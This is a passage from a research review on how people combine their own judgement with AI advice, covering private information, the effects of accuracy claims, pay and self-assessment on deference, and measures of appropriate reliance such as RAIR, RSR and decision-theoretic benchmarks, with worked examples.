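The third intervention taught people how to use their advantage, whereas merely telling them about it leaves them to work that out. The result may also differ from Holstein and colleagues' because of when the information was useful. The house-price model lacked the same three features for every house, so participants could learn a consistent correction from feedback. When private information matters only for some products, people need to respond differently each time, and knowing what the algorithm already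 includes helps them identify those products. The tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this explanation.

The possible gain also depends on how much information people and the model share. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten equally important, independent features plus noise. A simulated person and a model each saw some shared features and an equal number of private ones, and each learned to predict the outcome from those features. The expected squared errors below follow from that set-up.

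| Features both see | Private features each | Either alone | Average of the two | Model's prediction plus the person's private features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Averaging cuts the error by 2.5 with no shared features, but by only 0.5 with eight. Adding the private features to the model's prediction reduces the error more in every row, leaving only the noise that neither side could predict.

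Rastogi and colleagues required the joint prediction to lie between the person's and the model's, so they didn't simulate adding. This limit rules out the best answer in the promotion example (140, when the two predictions are 100 and 130). Within that limit, they chose the best weights for each case. The best joint prediction tended to blend both predictions when the two sides shared few features, and to use only one side's when they shared many. Choosing these weights requires knowing the true outcome, so the results show what was possible rather than a strategy anyone could follow.

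### Measuring the information people leave unused

The value check also works after an experiment, with people's answers in place of the model's output. If adding a feature or the model's prediction to their answers would still improve the decisions, people left some of its information unused. Guo and colleagues applied this check to deepfake detection, using 5,524 people's judgements of videos. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the information in the analysis, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so they had not used much of the information in those predictions.

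Researchers can also use the check to identify which information people neglect. For example, knowing whether a face in the video flickered would have improved people's judgements more than the AI's. Comparing accuracy alone would show that assisted people did worse than the AI, but not that training them to look for flicker might help.

However, the result depends on the answer format. Someone who becomes more confident in a "yes" because of a clue still gives the same yes-or-no answer. If the score rewards accurate probabilities, the check would then count the clue as partly unused, so researchers who use such a score should ask participants for a probability.

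Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts how useful a model will be to people. In their experiment, the model had the knowledge advantage. The 421 participants each predicted 12 house prices alone and then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so people could make little use of them.

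One model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%. But the researchers estimated that ideally combining people's own guesses with the six-feature model's predictions would cut the average error by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the four-feature model.

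In practice, participants' errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the other. These reductions can exceed the estimates because the rational agent already corrects the usual mistakes in people's guesses before seeing any advice. The models differed by 2.6 points in potential value but only 0.3 points in actual benefit.

Even that small difference seems to depend on a new display, which highlighted the features that gave the model information missing from people's guesses. Participants who saw the display improved by 6.94 points with the six-feature model and 5.31 with the other. If the groups were about the same size, participants who didn't see it improved by about 5.9 and 6.3 points, so the more complementary model was no better for people who weren't shown where its extra information came from. This fits the distinction between having information and knowing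 about it, although here the model had the extra information.

### Supplied knowledge and real expertise

Researchers can simulate expertise by showing participants a column of data hidden from the model. They then know exactly what participants have that the model lacks, and can estimate how useful it is and randomly assign who gets it. But participants only have to read a number off a screen, whereas a doctor has to notice that a patient looks frightened, decide whether it matters and weigh it against a risk score that may partly reflect the same problem.

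Photographs come closer to this. Holstein and colleagues cite an earlier house-price study by Hemmer's team, in which participants could see pictures of the houses, as evidence that people can combine contextual information with AI recommendations. People have to interpret a photograph, so they may differ in how much they learn from it. The value check is also harder, because researchers need an image model or human ratings to turn the picture into something a predictor can use.

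Researchers can also create complementary skills in the laboratory. In *You complete me*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) had people identify objects with an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from the same as theirs to perfectly complementary. Participants could tell where the assistant was expert and adjusted their reliance accordingly. The wording of the assistant's explanations also helped to guide them. But when expertise is perfectly complementary, a participant who knows the limits of her own knowledge can do very well by deferring whenever she doesn't recognise the object, without ever judging the assistant's answer.

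Real experts bring knowledge that no researcher would think to include in a dataset, along with the habits they have built up around it. Guo and colleagues found signs of such knowledge in chest X-rays. They compared radiologists' written reports with the predictions of five image models, using blood tests related to heart problems as the true answer. The reports and each model's predictions both contained information that the other lacked. The study doesn't show where the radiologists' extra information came from. They may have read the images differently or known things about the patients that weren't available to the models.

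That uncertainty is the main drawback of using experts. Researchers can't assign expertise at random or take it away, and experts differ from novices in confidence and attitudes to AI as well as knowledge. Experts also may not know which of their information the model lacks. Holstein and colleagues describe interviews in which child-welfare call screeners were unsure what information their model had. An expert who ignores good advice might be using private knowledge, or might wrongly assume that the model missed something obvious.

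Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also double-counted, treating the two as independent when they were correlated, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with AI assistance. A later study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), attributes people's weak response to AI advice more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI.

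People may also improve on a model's decisions without having any private information. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom experiment manage stock in a simulated business. Participants scored 0.534 on a normalised measure of profit when they had recommendations from a language model that could use a standard ordering formula. The language model and formula scored 0.482 without people, and people with only the formula's recommendations scored 0.466. Baek and colleagues found that participants stepped in when the language model misread the situation, for instance when it failed to notice that an order had been lost. The order history showed the missing delivery, so the participants' advantage seems to have been in capability rather than private information.

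An experimenter can combine the realism of experts with some of the control of a hidden column by recruiting experts and randomly withholding one item they would normally have, such as the patient's medical history. Also randomizing whether participants see a notice about the model's inputs gives the 2×2 design again, but with participants who know what the item means. The experiment would measure how much that item helps experts. The rest of their expertise would remain uncontrolled but would be equal, on average, across the groups.

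## How accuracy claims, feedback, pay and self-assessment lead people to defer

An accuracy gap changes people's behaviour only if they notice it or someone tells them about it. Participants never see the two baselines, so they form a rough idea of whether the model is better than they are from what the experimenter claims about it, which answers turn out to be right, what they earn and how hard the task feels. Someone who believes the model is ten points more accurate than she is has a reason to follow it, even if she is mistaken, but the effect on her score depends on the true gap.

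### Claims and track records

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments to test how trust in a model is affected by its stated accuracy on held-out data (cases kept back from its training) and by the accuracy participants observed for themselves. They measured trust by how often participants revised their predictions to match the model's, and by asking them. They found that both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what participants then observed.

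Later work also examined the model's confidence in each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that this confidence affected how accurate people believed a model to be. But the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform.

Making an AI system's stated accuracy easier to understand may not help people use its advice better. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain the accuracy figure. People understood the figure better, but their reliance on the system and their results with it did not necessarily improve.

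Many experimenters unintentionally announce accuracy by reporting practice scores. Zhang and colleagues told participants how they and the model had each done on the last ten training cases. If a person is right 65% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the person has a 40% chance of at least matching the model's score on ten cases and a 23% chance of beating it. Participants in the same condition therefore began the main task with conflicting evidence about the same gap. Feedback after each trial corrects this slowly, since about one participant in five would still have matched or beaten the model over the 40 task trials. Experimenters who want everyone to start with the same belief can instead announce the human and model accuracy rates from a pilot.

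### Learning from feedback

Participants often trust the model too much at first, then become more selective. In Li and Steyvers's 2026 experiment, participants judged whether an AI's answers were right without being told that only half of them were. When the AI's confidence scores were reliable, participants accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. Overall acceptance fell only from 60% to 54%, so participants mainly changed which answers they accepted.

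Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a simple model of what a participant believes. It turns the displayed confidence into a believed accuracy:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the scores. After each trial, b changes by a learning rate times the surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the believed accuracy. The fitted starting value of b was 0.60, so participants initially believed the AI to be about 65% accurate when it displayed 50% confidence. If the AI is then wrong, the surprise is −0.65, and an invented learning rate of 0.2 would lower b to 0.47 and the believed accuracy to about 62%. The update to w also depends on the displayed confidence, and a score of 50% leaves w unchanged because its log-odds are zero.

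This account helps explain the behaviour of participants who never learned to use reversed confidence scores, where high confidence meant a probable error. Their estimated sensitivity to the scores ended at almost exactly zero, compared with −2.15 for those who learned the pattern. They had apparently stopped using the scores without realising that they could interpret them in reverse.

The conditions were very favourable for learning because the correct verdict appeared immediately after every trial and an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the scores alone.

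How a system presents probabilities can also change how closely people follow it without changing how much they say they trust it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested each of five versions of a rain forecaster on 30 people. Participants saw 20 forecasts, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and learned after each forecast whether it had rained. A second task used loan decisions.

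Calibrating the model's probabilities was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with its predictions. Nizri and colleagues then added a correction based on prospect theory, a behavioural economics theory in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the setting they used, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%, so the correction moves the displayed numbers closer to 0% or 100%. With this correction, decisions correlated with predictions significantly more than in any other version, while reported trust stayed the same.

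A higher correlation means that people followed the forecasts more closely, which is an improvement only if the forecasts are accurate enough to justify it. Participants in the rain task had no other information about the day, so they had little to contribute. When people have their own evidence, exaggerated probabilities could just as easily lead them to abandon a right answer.

### What the pay rewards

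Experimenters usually pay for accuracy so that participants will try hard, but this can also reward copying the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues added 5 cents to a $3 base payment for each right final answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one, a difference of 7 cents per answer. Over 40 trials, someone who always followed the model, which was 75% accurate, would get four more answers right than someone answering alone with 65% accuracy, and earn 28 cents more.

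Bansal and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each right answer on the reviews, with no deductions, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%. Participants who copied every answer from the model, which was 84% accurate, could not earn the bonus. The table compares the two schemes for a participant who gets exactly the stated share right. The accuracies in the last row are invented.

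| Strategy | Income profiles (40 trials) | Beer reviews (50 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 65% right, $1.02 | 82% right, $2.05 |
| Always copy the model | 75% right, $1.30 | 84% right, $2.10 |
| Use the advice selectively | 85% right, $1.58 | 92% right, $2.80 |

Copying the model earned less on the reviews mainly because the accuracy gap was only two points. The bonus changed the reward for beating the model, which was 70 cents for an eight-point lead on the reviews and 28 cents for a ten-point lead on the income profiles.

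On the law questions, Bansal and colleagues paid participants 30 cents per right answer, plus a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85% accuracy. The model's own accuracy was 65%, so copying its answers was enough to reach the first two thresholds but not the third. A participant who would have got nine of the 20 questions right alone would have earned $3.70, but could have earned $5.90 by copying. The scheme therefore strongly rewarded default deference for such a participant.

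A bonus threshold can also be too high to motivate participants. In *Are You Really Sure?*, participants earned a $1 bonus for accuracy above 90%, which meant at least 19 right answers on 20 income profiles. Someone who is right 78% of the time would reach that threshold about 5% of the time. For most people, this was close to flat pay, which rewards finishing quickly.

Saving time is probably the larger temptation to defer in all these studies. A review took about 17 seconds to judge, so 50 took around 14 minutes. A participant who copied the model's answer every three seconds would have finished in two and a half minutes and earned $2.10. Bansal and colleagues excluded participants whose median time was under two seconds, but that rule would not have excluded this one. Zhang and colleagues made copying less attractive by requiring an initial answer and disabling the submit button for ten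 seconds.

None of these experiments varied the pay while keeping the task the same, so the calculations show only what a participant who cared solely about money would do. Participants in the income experiment evidently didn't do this. Their average bonus was $1.16, which corresponds to 28 right answers out of 40, or 70%. That is halfway between the results of answering alone and copying the model, and 14 cents less than copying would have earned them.

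### Misjudging one's own accuracy

People may pass up an advantage like this because they don't think the model is better than they are. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice, and those who showed the effect relied on the AI significantly less than the others.

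He and colleagues tried to correct these self-assessments with a tutorial. When participants chose a wrong answer, the tutorial explained why it was wrong and why the right answer was right. Self-assessments became much more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves also relied on the AI more appropriately, but He and colleagues describe the overall improvement in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial. He and colleagues suggest that these participants learned they were better than they had thought and then felt superior to the AI.

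That last result is less surprising if the model is more accurate than the person. People who underestimate themselves then defer more, which raises their scores, and correcting the underestimate removes that benefit. The classification of participants is also noisy, because an unlucky run of questions turns a reasonable estimate of one's own score into an overestimate.

*Are You Really Sure?* studied people's confidence in individual answers on the income task. The researchers measured *calibration error* by sorting each person's answers into confidence bands, finding the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Someone who always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

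Among 94 participants who received no help with their confidence, a larger calibration error went with more rejection of good advice (a correlation of 0.40) and also with more acceptance of bad advice (0.34). The researchers then tried three exercises on another 241 people, who worked without a model:

- Some had to name features of the profile that pointed the other way, and say why their answer might be wrong.
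- Others bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- A feedback group did 20 extra cases, learning after each one whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only arguing the opposite and receiving feedback reduced calibration error. The control group's confidence matched their accuracy worst, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than either of these two groups rated theirs. People who judge their own accuracy poorly may therefore be unaware that they do.

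The last experiment added the model's advice and its confidence scores. Of the 117 participants, 57 first went through the feedback exercise. They were more likely than the other 60 to choose whichever answer, their own or the model's, had the higher confidence. They also made fewer errors when the model was right, which the researchers report as reduced under-reliance, but not when it was wrong.

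The evidence for better reliance is weaker than this suggests. The under-reliance measure counts every wrong final answer on a case that the model got right, so it falls if people's first answers improve, even if they treat advice as before. First answers did improve, averaging 78% in the feedback group, already above the model's 75%, and final answers were not significantly better. Neither the switch rate nor accuracy in disagreements differed significantly between the groups. The feedback group had seen 20 more solved cases, so practice is an obvious explanation for the improvement, although two exercises in the earlier experiment raised accuracy without revealing any answers.

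Matching people's accuracy to a model's doesn't control what they believe about their own accuracy or the model's. Suppose both are right 70% of the time. A participant who thinks she scores 80% will tend to keep her answers, and one who thinks he scores 60% will tend to adopt the model's. Neither is judging the case at hand, and both will average 70%. People can therefore keep deferring by default when it no longer improves their accuracy, and researchers can't detect this from the accuracy figures. They can at least ask participants, after the task, to estimate their own accuracy and the model's.

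### Ignoring shared information

A person who knows exactly how accurate she and the model are can still combine their judgements badly if she doesn't know how much of their information overlaps. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences of ignoring this overlap, a mistake they call *correlation neglect*. Agarwal and three co-authors reported the same mistake among radiologists, who counted shared information twice.

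In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity by averaging noisy clues, some of which both of them have. More clues make an estimate more precise. Let P be the precision of the person's clues, A that of the AI's, and K that of what anyone knows beforehand. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She weights the two estimates by their precision, as if they shared nothing. The expected squared errors are

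person alone: 1 / (K + P)

AI alone: 1 / (K + A)

person with AI: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = K + P + A

The last term is the error that overlap adds. With K, P and A all equal to 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. At an overlap of 60%, the assisted person's error is 0.47, compared with 0.44 for someone who allowed for the shared clues. At 80%, the assisted person's error is 0.51, so she does worse with the advice than alone.

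If the overlap is at most one half, assistance always improves on the person alone. Above one half, it does so only if the AI's precision exceeds

(K + P)(2λ − 1)

A weak AI that mostly repeats what she knows therefore does harm. There is also an upper limit, beyond which the assisted person still beats the unassisted one but the AI would do better by itself:

[P − 2λK + √((P − 2λK)² + 8λP(K + P))] / 4λ

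With K and P again equal to 1, complementary performance is possible in these ranges:

| Overlap | AI precision at which the assisted person beats both |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | up to 2.56 |
| 50% | up to 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | none |

The range narrows around 1, where the AI and the person are equally precise, and the formulas imply that it includes 1 whenever it exists. For people who make this mistake, comparable performance is therefore the safest condition in which to look for complementary performance, and a large gap in either direction can hide it. The argument is purely theoretical, and Amin and colleagues assume that people judge both precisions correctly, which the experiments on self-assessment give good reason to doubt.

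### Saving effort

Following a model also saves work, and the better the model, the less a person loses by not checking it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included real test results. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or no AI, and they knew which kind they had. Few experiments vary the model's accuracy within a single task like this.

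In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with a higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one. Those with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the applications, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with the AI over time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI also made worse decisions than those with no AI, but the abstract of Dell'Acqua's paper compares only better and worse AI.

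Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter sees the AI's signal and either accepts it or finds out the truth at a cost. She checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds that cost, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. The table works this out for a share of one fifth, assuming half of the candidates are good.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates she checks | Her accuracy |
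| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 99% |
| 75% | 60% | 96% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96% |
| 94% | 12% | 98% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The recruiter's accuracy falls and then recovers as the AI improves. Her choice is reasonable because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. Her employer, who doesn't share the effort, may value the accuracy more. The fall is steep here partly because checking always reveals the truth, so a recruiter without any AI would make no mistakes. Dell'Acqua notes that if checking were fallible, the curve would be J-shaped, and the best AI would raise her accuracy above its starting level.

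Effort cannot explain everything the recruiters did. The effects came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who improved on the lower-quality AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua says that thinking for themselves hurt them when the AI was perfect. Recruiters who accepted a perfect AI's advice without any effort would make no errors, so any errors in that condition came from overruling it.

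### Do better models produce deference by default?

Deferring by default to a superior model improves people's decisions, but much of the evidence suggests that they don't defer enough. Participants in the income experiment gave up money by deciding for themselves, and people who overestimate themselves resist advice that would help them. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data mostly kept their own diagnosis when they disagreed with a stronger AI. Lai and Tan's participants could have copied a far better model but fell well short of its accuracy.

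These findings are compatible with Dell'Acqua's, because changing an answer one has already given is different from accepting advice without examining the case. The clinicians and the income participants had to answer before they saw any advice, so the main remaining risk was that they would hold on to their own answers too stubbornly. Someone who sees the advice first can skim the case and accept a plausible recommendation without ever forming a conflicting view. The veterinary radiologists described earlier fit this pattern, since those who committed to a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often. A researcher who requires a first answer may therefore find too little deference in a task where ordinary users, who don't take that step, would show too much.

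An experiment could separate these causes by varying, within one task, the model's real accuracy, what participants are told about it and whether they answer before seeing the advice. If people defer because they believe the model is accurate, announcing high accuracy should make them switch to its answer more often, even when its real accuracy stays the same. If they defer to save effort, a better model should reduce the time they spend on each case, mostly when the advice comes first.

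## Measuring reliance separately from the accuracy gap

An experimenter testing whether a display or an accuracy claim changed how people rely on a model needs a measure that doesn't change when only the baselines do. None of the common measures fully meets this requirement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, eight under-reliance, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch rate. Of a newer pair of measures, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) appeared in ten studies and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) in nine.

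### The formulas and the trials they use

In the ten-borrower example, two participants had the same switch rate and agreement rate. Participant A switched to the model's answer for borrowers 5 and 6, where the model was right. Participant B switched for borrowers 8 and 9, where the model was wrong.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | final answers matching the model's / all trials | 7/10 | 7/10 |
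| Switch rate | switches to the model's answer / initial disagreements | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Accuracy in disagreements | right final answers / initial disagreements | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Over-reliance | final answers matching the model's / trials with wrong advice | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Under-reliance | final answers differing from the model's / trials with right advice | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| RAIR | switches to the model's answer / trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | 2/3 | 0/3 |
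| RSR | first answers kept / trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 2/2 | 0/2 |

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR in 2023. RAIR uses only the risk trials, and RSR uses only the opportunity trials. The over-reliance and under-reliance scores, like the agreement rate, include trials on which the person and the model agreed from the start, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) identifies as a drawback. Participant A's whole over-reliance score comes from one such trial, borrower 10.

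Some researchers define over-reliance and under-reliance differently. Srinivasan and Thomason calculate both from initial disagreements alone, so on a yes/no task over-reliance is 1 − RSR and under-reliance is 1 − RAIR. By their definition, participant A's over-reliance is zero instead of one third. On questions with more than two options, a participant and the model can disagree when both are wrong. Those trials count towards the switch rate but not towards RAIR or RSR.

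For numerical answers, researchers often measure reliance with the *weight of advice*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as how far people shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Someone who first values a house at $200,000, sees an AI prediction of $300,000 and settles on $240,000 has moved 40% of the way, which gives a weight of 0.4. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the person's first estimate and the AI's prediction are.

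### The same behaviour with different baselines

Suppose people switch to the AI's answer 60% of the time when they are wrong and it is right, and 30% of the time when they are right and it is wrong. Their RAIR is 60% and their RSR is 70%. The table applies these rates to four pairs of baselines, assuming a yes/no task and independent errors.

| People alone | Model alone | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Change in accuracy |
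| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51.1% | 87% | 78% | 56% | 64% | 20% | +23.5 points |
| 65% | 75% | 78% | 49% | 55% | 14% | +10.9 points |
| 80% | 60% | 73% | 38% | 44% | 8% | −2.4 points |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% | 37% | 4% | +2.7 points |

The switch rate rises with the accuracy gap because a better model is right in more of the disagreements, and people follow correct advice more often. Over-reliance falls as people become more accurate, because they share fewer of the model's errors before seeing its advice. A researcher who compared the first and last rows might conclude that people had become much more careful, although they handled disagreements the same way.

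The last column follows from

assisted accuracy = H + risk × RAIR − opportunity × (1 − RSR)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of this formula for independent errors. When RAIR equals 1 − RSR, people follow right and wrong advice at the same rate, and the formula reduces to the switching identity.

The agreement rate is even less informative about accuracy if the experimenter doesn't know which advice people followed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a model is right two thirds of the time and people follow it on two thirds of trials, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. They score 100% if they follow the model only when it is right.

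RAIR and RSR are constant in the table only because the example assumes they are. In a real study, a better model may make subtler errors that are harder to reject, so RSR could fall even if people were just as careful. The two measures control for how often each kind of disagreement occurs, but not for how hard those disagreements are.

### More switching or better switching

If a reassuring logo makes people follow more advice, both correct and incorrect, it raises RAIR and lowers RSR, so reporting only RAIR would make the logo look helpful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples showed this pattern. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with explanations based on features alone (99% interval), and RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation (95% interval).

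A simple check is to subtract the rate of following wrong advice from the rate of following right advice:

RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

The result is zero for anyone who switches at random, however often. This helps interpret *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. Average RAIR fell from 0.55 with the balanced model to 0.12 with the unbalanced one, while average RSR rose from 0.58 to 0.75.

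The higher RSR might suggest that people had become better at rejecting bad advice. But the difference between the two rates went from +0.13 to −0.13, so they had mainly stopped listening, and the little they still accepted was poorly chosen. (With three possible diagnoses, some who abandoned a right answer may have chosen neither their first answer nor the model's, so these differences are approximate.)

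Berger and colleagues separate the same two things with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for distinguishing how well people detect something from how readily they report it. They treat right advice as the signal:

discrimination d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

response bias c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people only weakly distinguished right advice from wrong and took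 too little of it. In the 16 conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or c.

Accuracy can also stay the same while people change how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to judgements people made with different AI interfaces. Overall accuracy was similar, but people required less evidence when the interface recommended an answer than when they worked without AI. Expertise did not prevent this shift.

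Researchers can test directly whether a display helps people tell right advice from wrong by checking whether its effect on following advice depends on whether the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387), so the paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling them apart. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

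### Judging decisions by what people could know

RAIR and RSR measure decisions by their outcomes. So does the common definition of appropriate reliance that Fok and Weld describe in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Nobody can do this reliably without knowing the answers. Following advice that has an 80% chance of being right is a good decision, even in the 20% of cases where the advice is wrong.

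Suppose a participant and a model disagree on 100 yes/no cases. The model's confidence is high in 50 cases, and the model is right in 40 of them (80%). Its confidence is low in the other 50, and the model is right in 20 of them (40%). If she has only the confidence score to go on, her best policy is to follow the model when its confidence is high and keep her own answer when it is low. She then gets 70 cases right, 40 by following the model and 30 by keeping her own answer. Even this policy scores below 100% on both outcome measures. Her RAIR is 67%, because she follows the model in 40 of the 60 cases where it is right, and her RSR is 75%, because she keeps her own answer in 30 of the 40 cases where the model is wrong.

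Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare participants with this achievable best instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the *rational baseline*, the score from always using the better source. Always following the model gets 60 right and always keeping her own answer gets 40, so the baseline is 60.
2. Find the *rational benchmark*, the expected score of someone who makes the best use of the available information to choose between the two answers. Here it is 70.
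3. Subtract the first from the second. The difference, 10, is the *value of rational complementation*, the most that anyone can expect to gain by choosing case by case.
4. Take the participant's switch rate and find the best score possible at that rate. An ideal participant would rank the disagreements by the model's advantage over her and follow it in the top ones until she had used up the rate.
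5. Split her shortfall from the benchmark into two losses.

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − best score at her switch rate) / value of rational complementation

discrimination loss = (best score at her switch rate − her score) / value of rational complementation

The table gives the losses in right answers, before the division by 10.

| Policy | Switch rate | Right answers | Best at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
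| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow only high-confidence advice | 50% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 100% | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Follow 45 high-confidence and 35 low-confidence answers | 80% | 60 | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| Flip a coin each time | 50% | 50 | 70 | 0 | 20 |

The coin-flipper has exactly the ideal switch rate but the worst score. She would score higher if she always followed the model. The two middle policies both score 60, but someone who always follows needs to learn to refuse some advice, while the person in the third row also needs to change which advice they refuse.

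Guo and colleagues measure the losses in points scored because people can switch at the wrong rate and still lose few points. If the model were right in 49% of the low-confidence cases instead of 40%, someone who always followed it would still switch twice as often as is ideal, but would lose only one right answer in 100 instead of ten.

### Two experiments reanalysed

In Lai and Tan's fake-review study, the framework's rational benchmark was only marginally above the model's own accuracy, so even an ideal user of the human answers could barely have improved on the model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

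In the reanalysis, the heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. The proposed explanation is that the statement helped people tell when the model's answer was better than their own. That is hard to reconcile with what participants saw, since a single accuracy figure doesn't identify the model's mistakes. It could have helped people weigh the model's accuracy against their own uncertainty, but the reanalysis doesn't test this.

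The LSAT part of Bansal and colleagues' study had more room for good judgement. The assisted groups beat both baselines, but only by a small part of the gap between the rational baseline and the rational benchmark. Participants followed the model more often than the ideal rate, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this caused little loss. Most of the loss came from accepting advice in the wrong cases, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations to show when the model tends to be right, instead of describing how it reached its answer or trying to adjust people's overall trust.

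### How much to trust the benchmark

The worked example has only two kinds of disagreement, so the benchmark is easy to calculate. Real cases contain far more information. Each hotel review has its own text, and an agent who can use that text might do much better than one who sees only the confidence score. Researchers have to estimate how well that agent would do, and they usually have few answers for each case.

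Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's own data as the complete truth about each case, so the agent effectively knows every correct answer. In the worked example, it would recognise all 60 cases where the model is right and score 100. The best score at a 50% switch rate would be 90. A participant who followed only high-confidence advice would appear to have a reliance loss of 10 and a discrimination loss of 20, even though this was the best she could do.

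For the lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters, find the best choice for each cluster, and check the result on held-out data. Their main figures use the upper bound, but the lower bound led to the same conclusions. This agreement is reassuring, but less so for the LSAT task, which had only 20 questions. If the split was by trial, the same questions would appear in both halves, and the agent could still learn their answers. Holding out whole questions would be a stricter test. The finding that participants lost more by choosing badly than by switching at the wrong rate is plausible, but the size of the loss from choosing badly depends on how much information they could have used.

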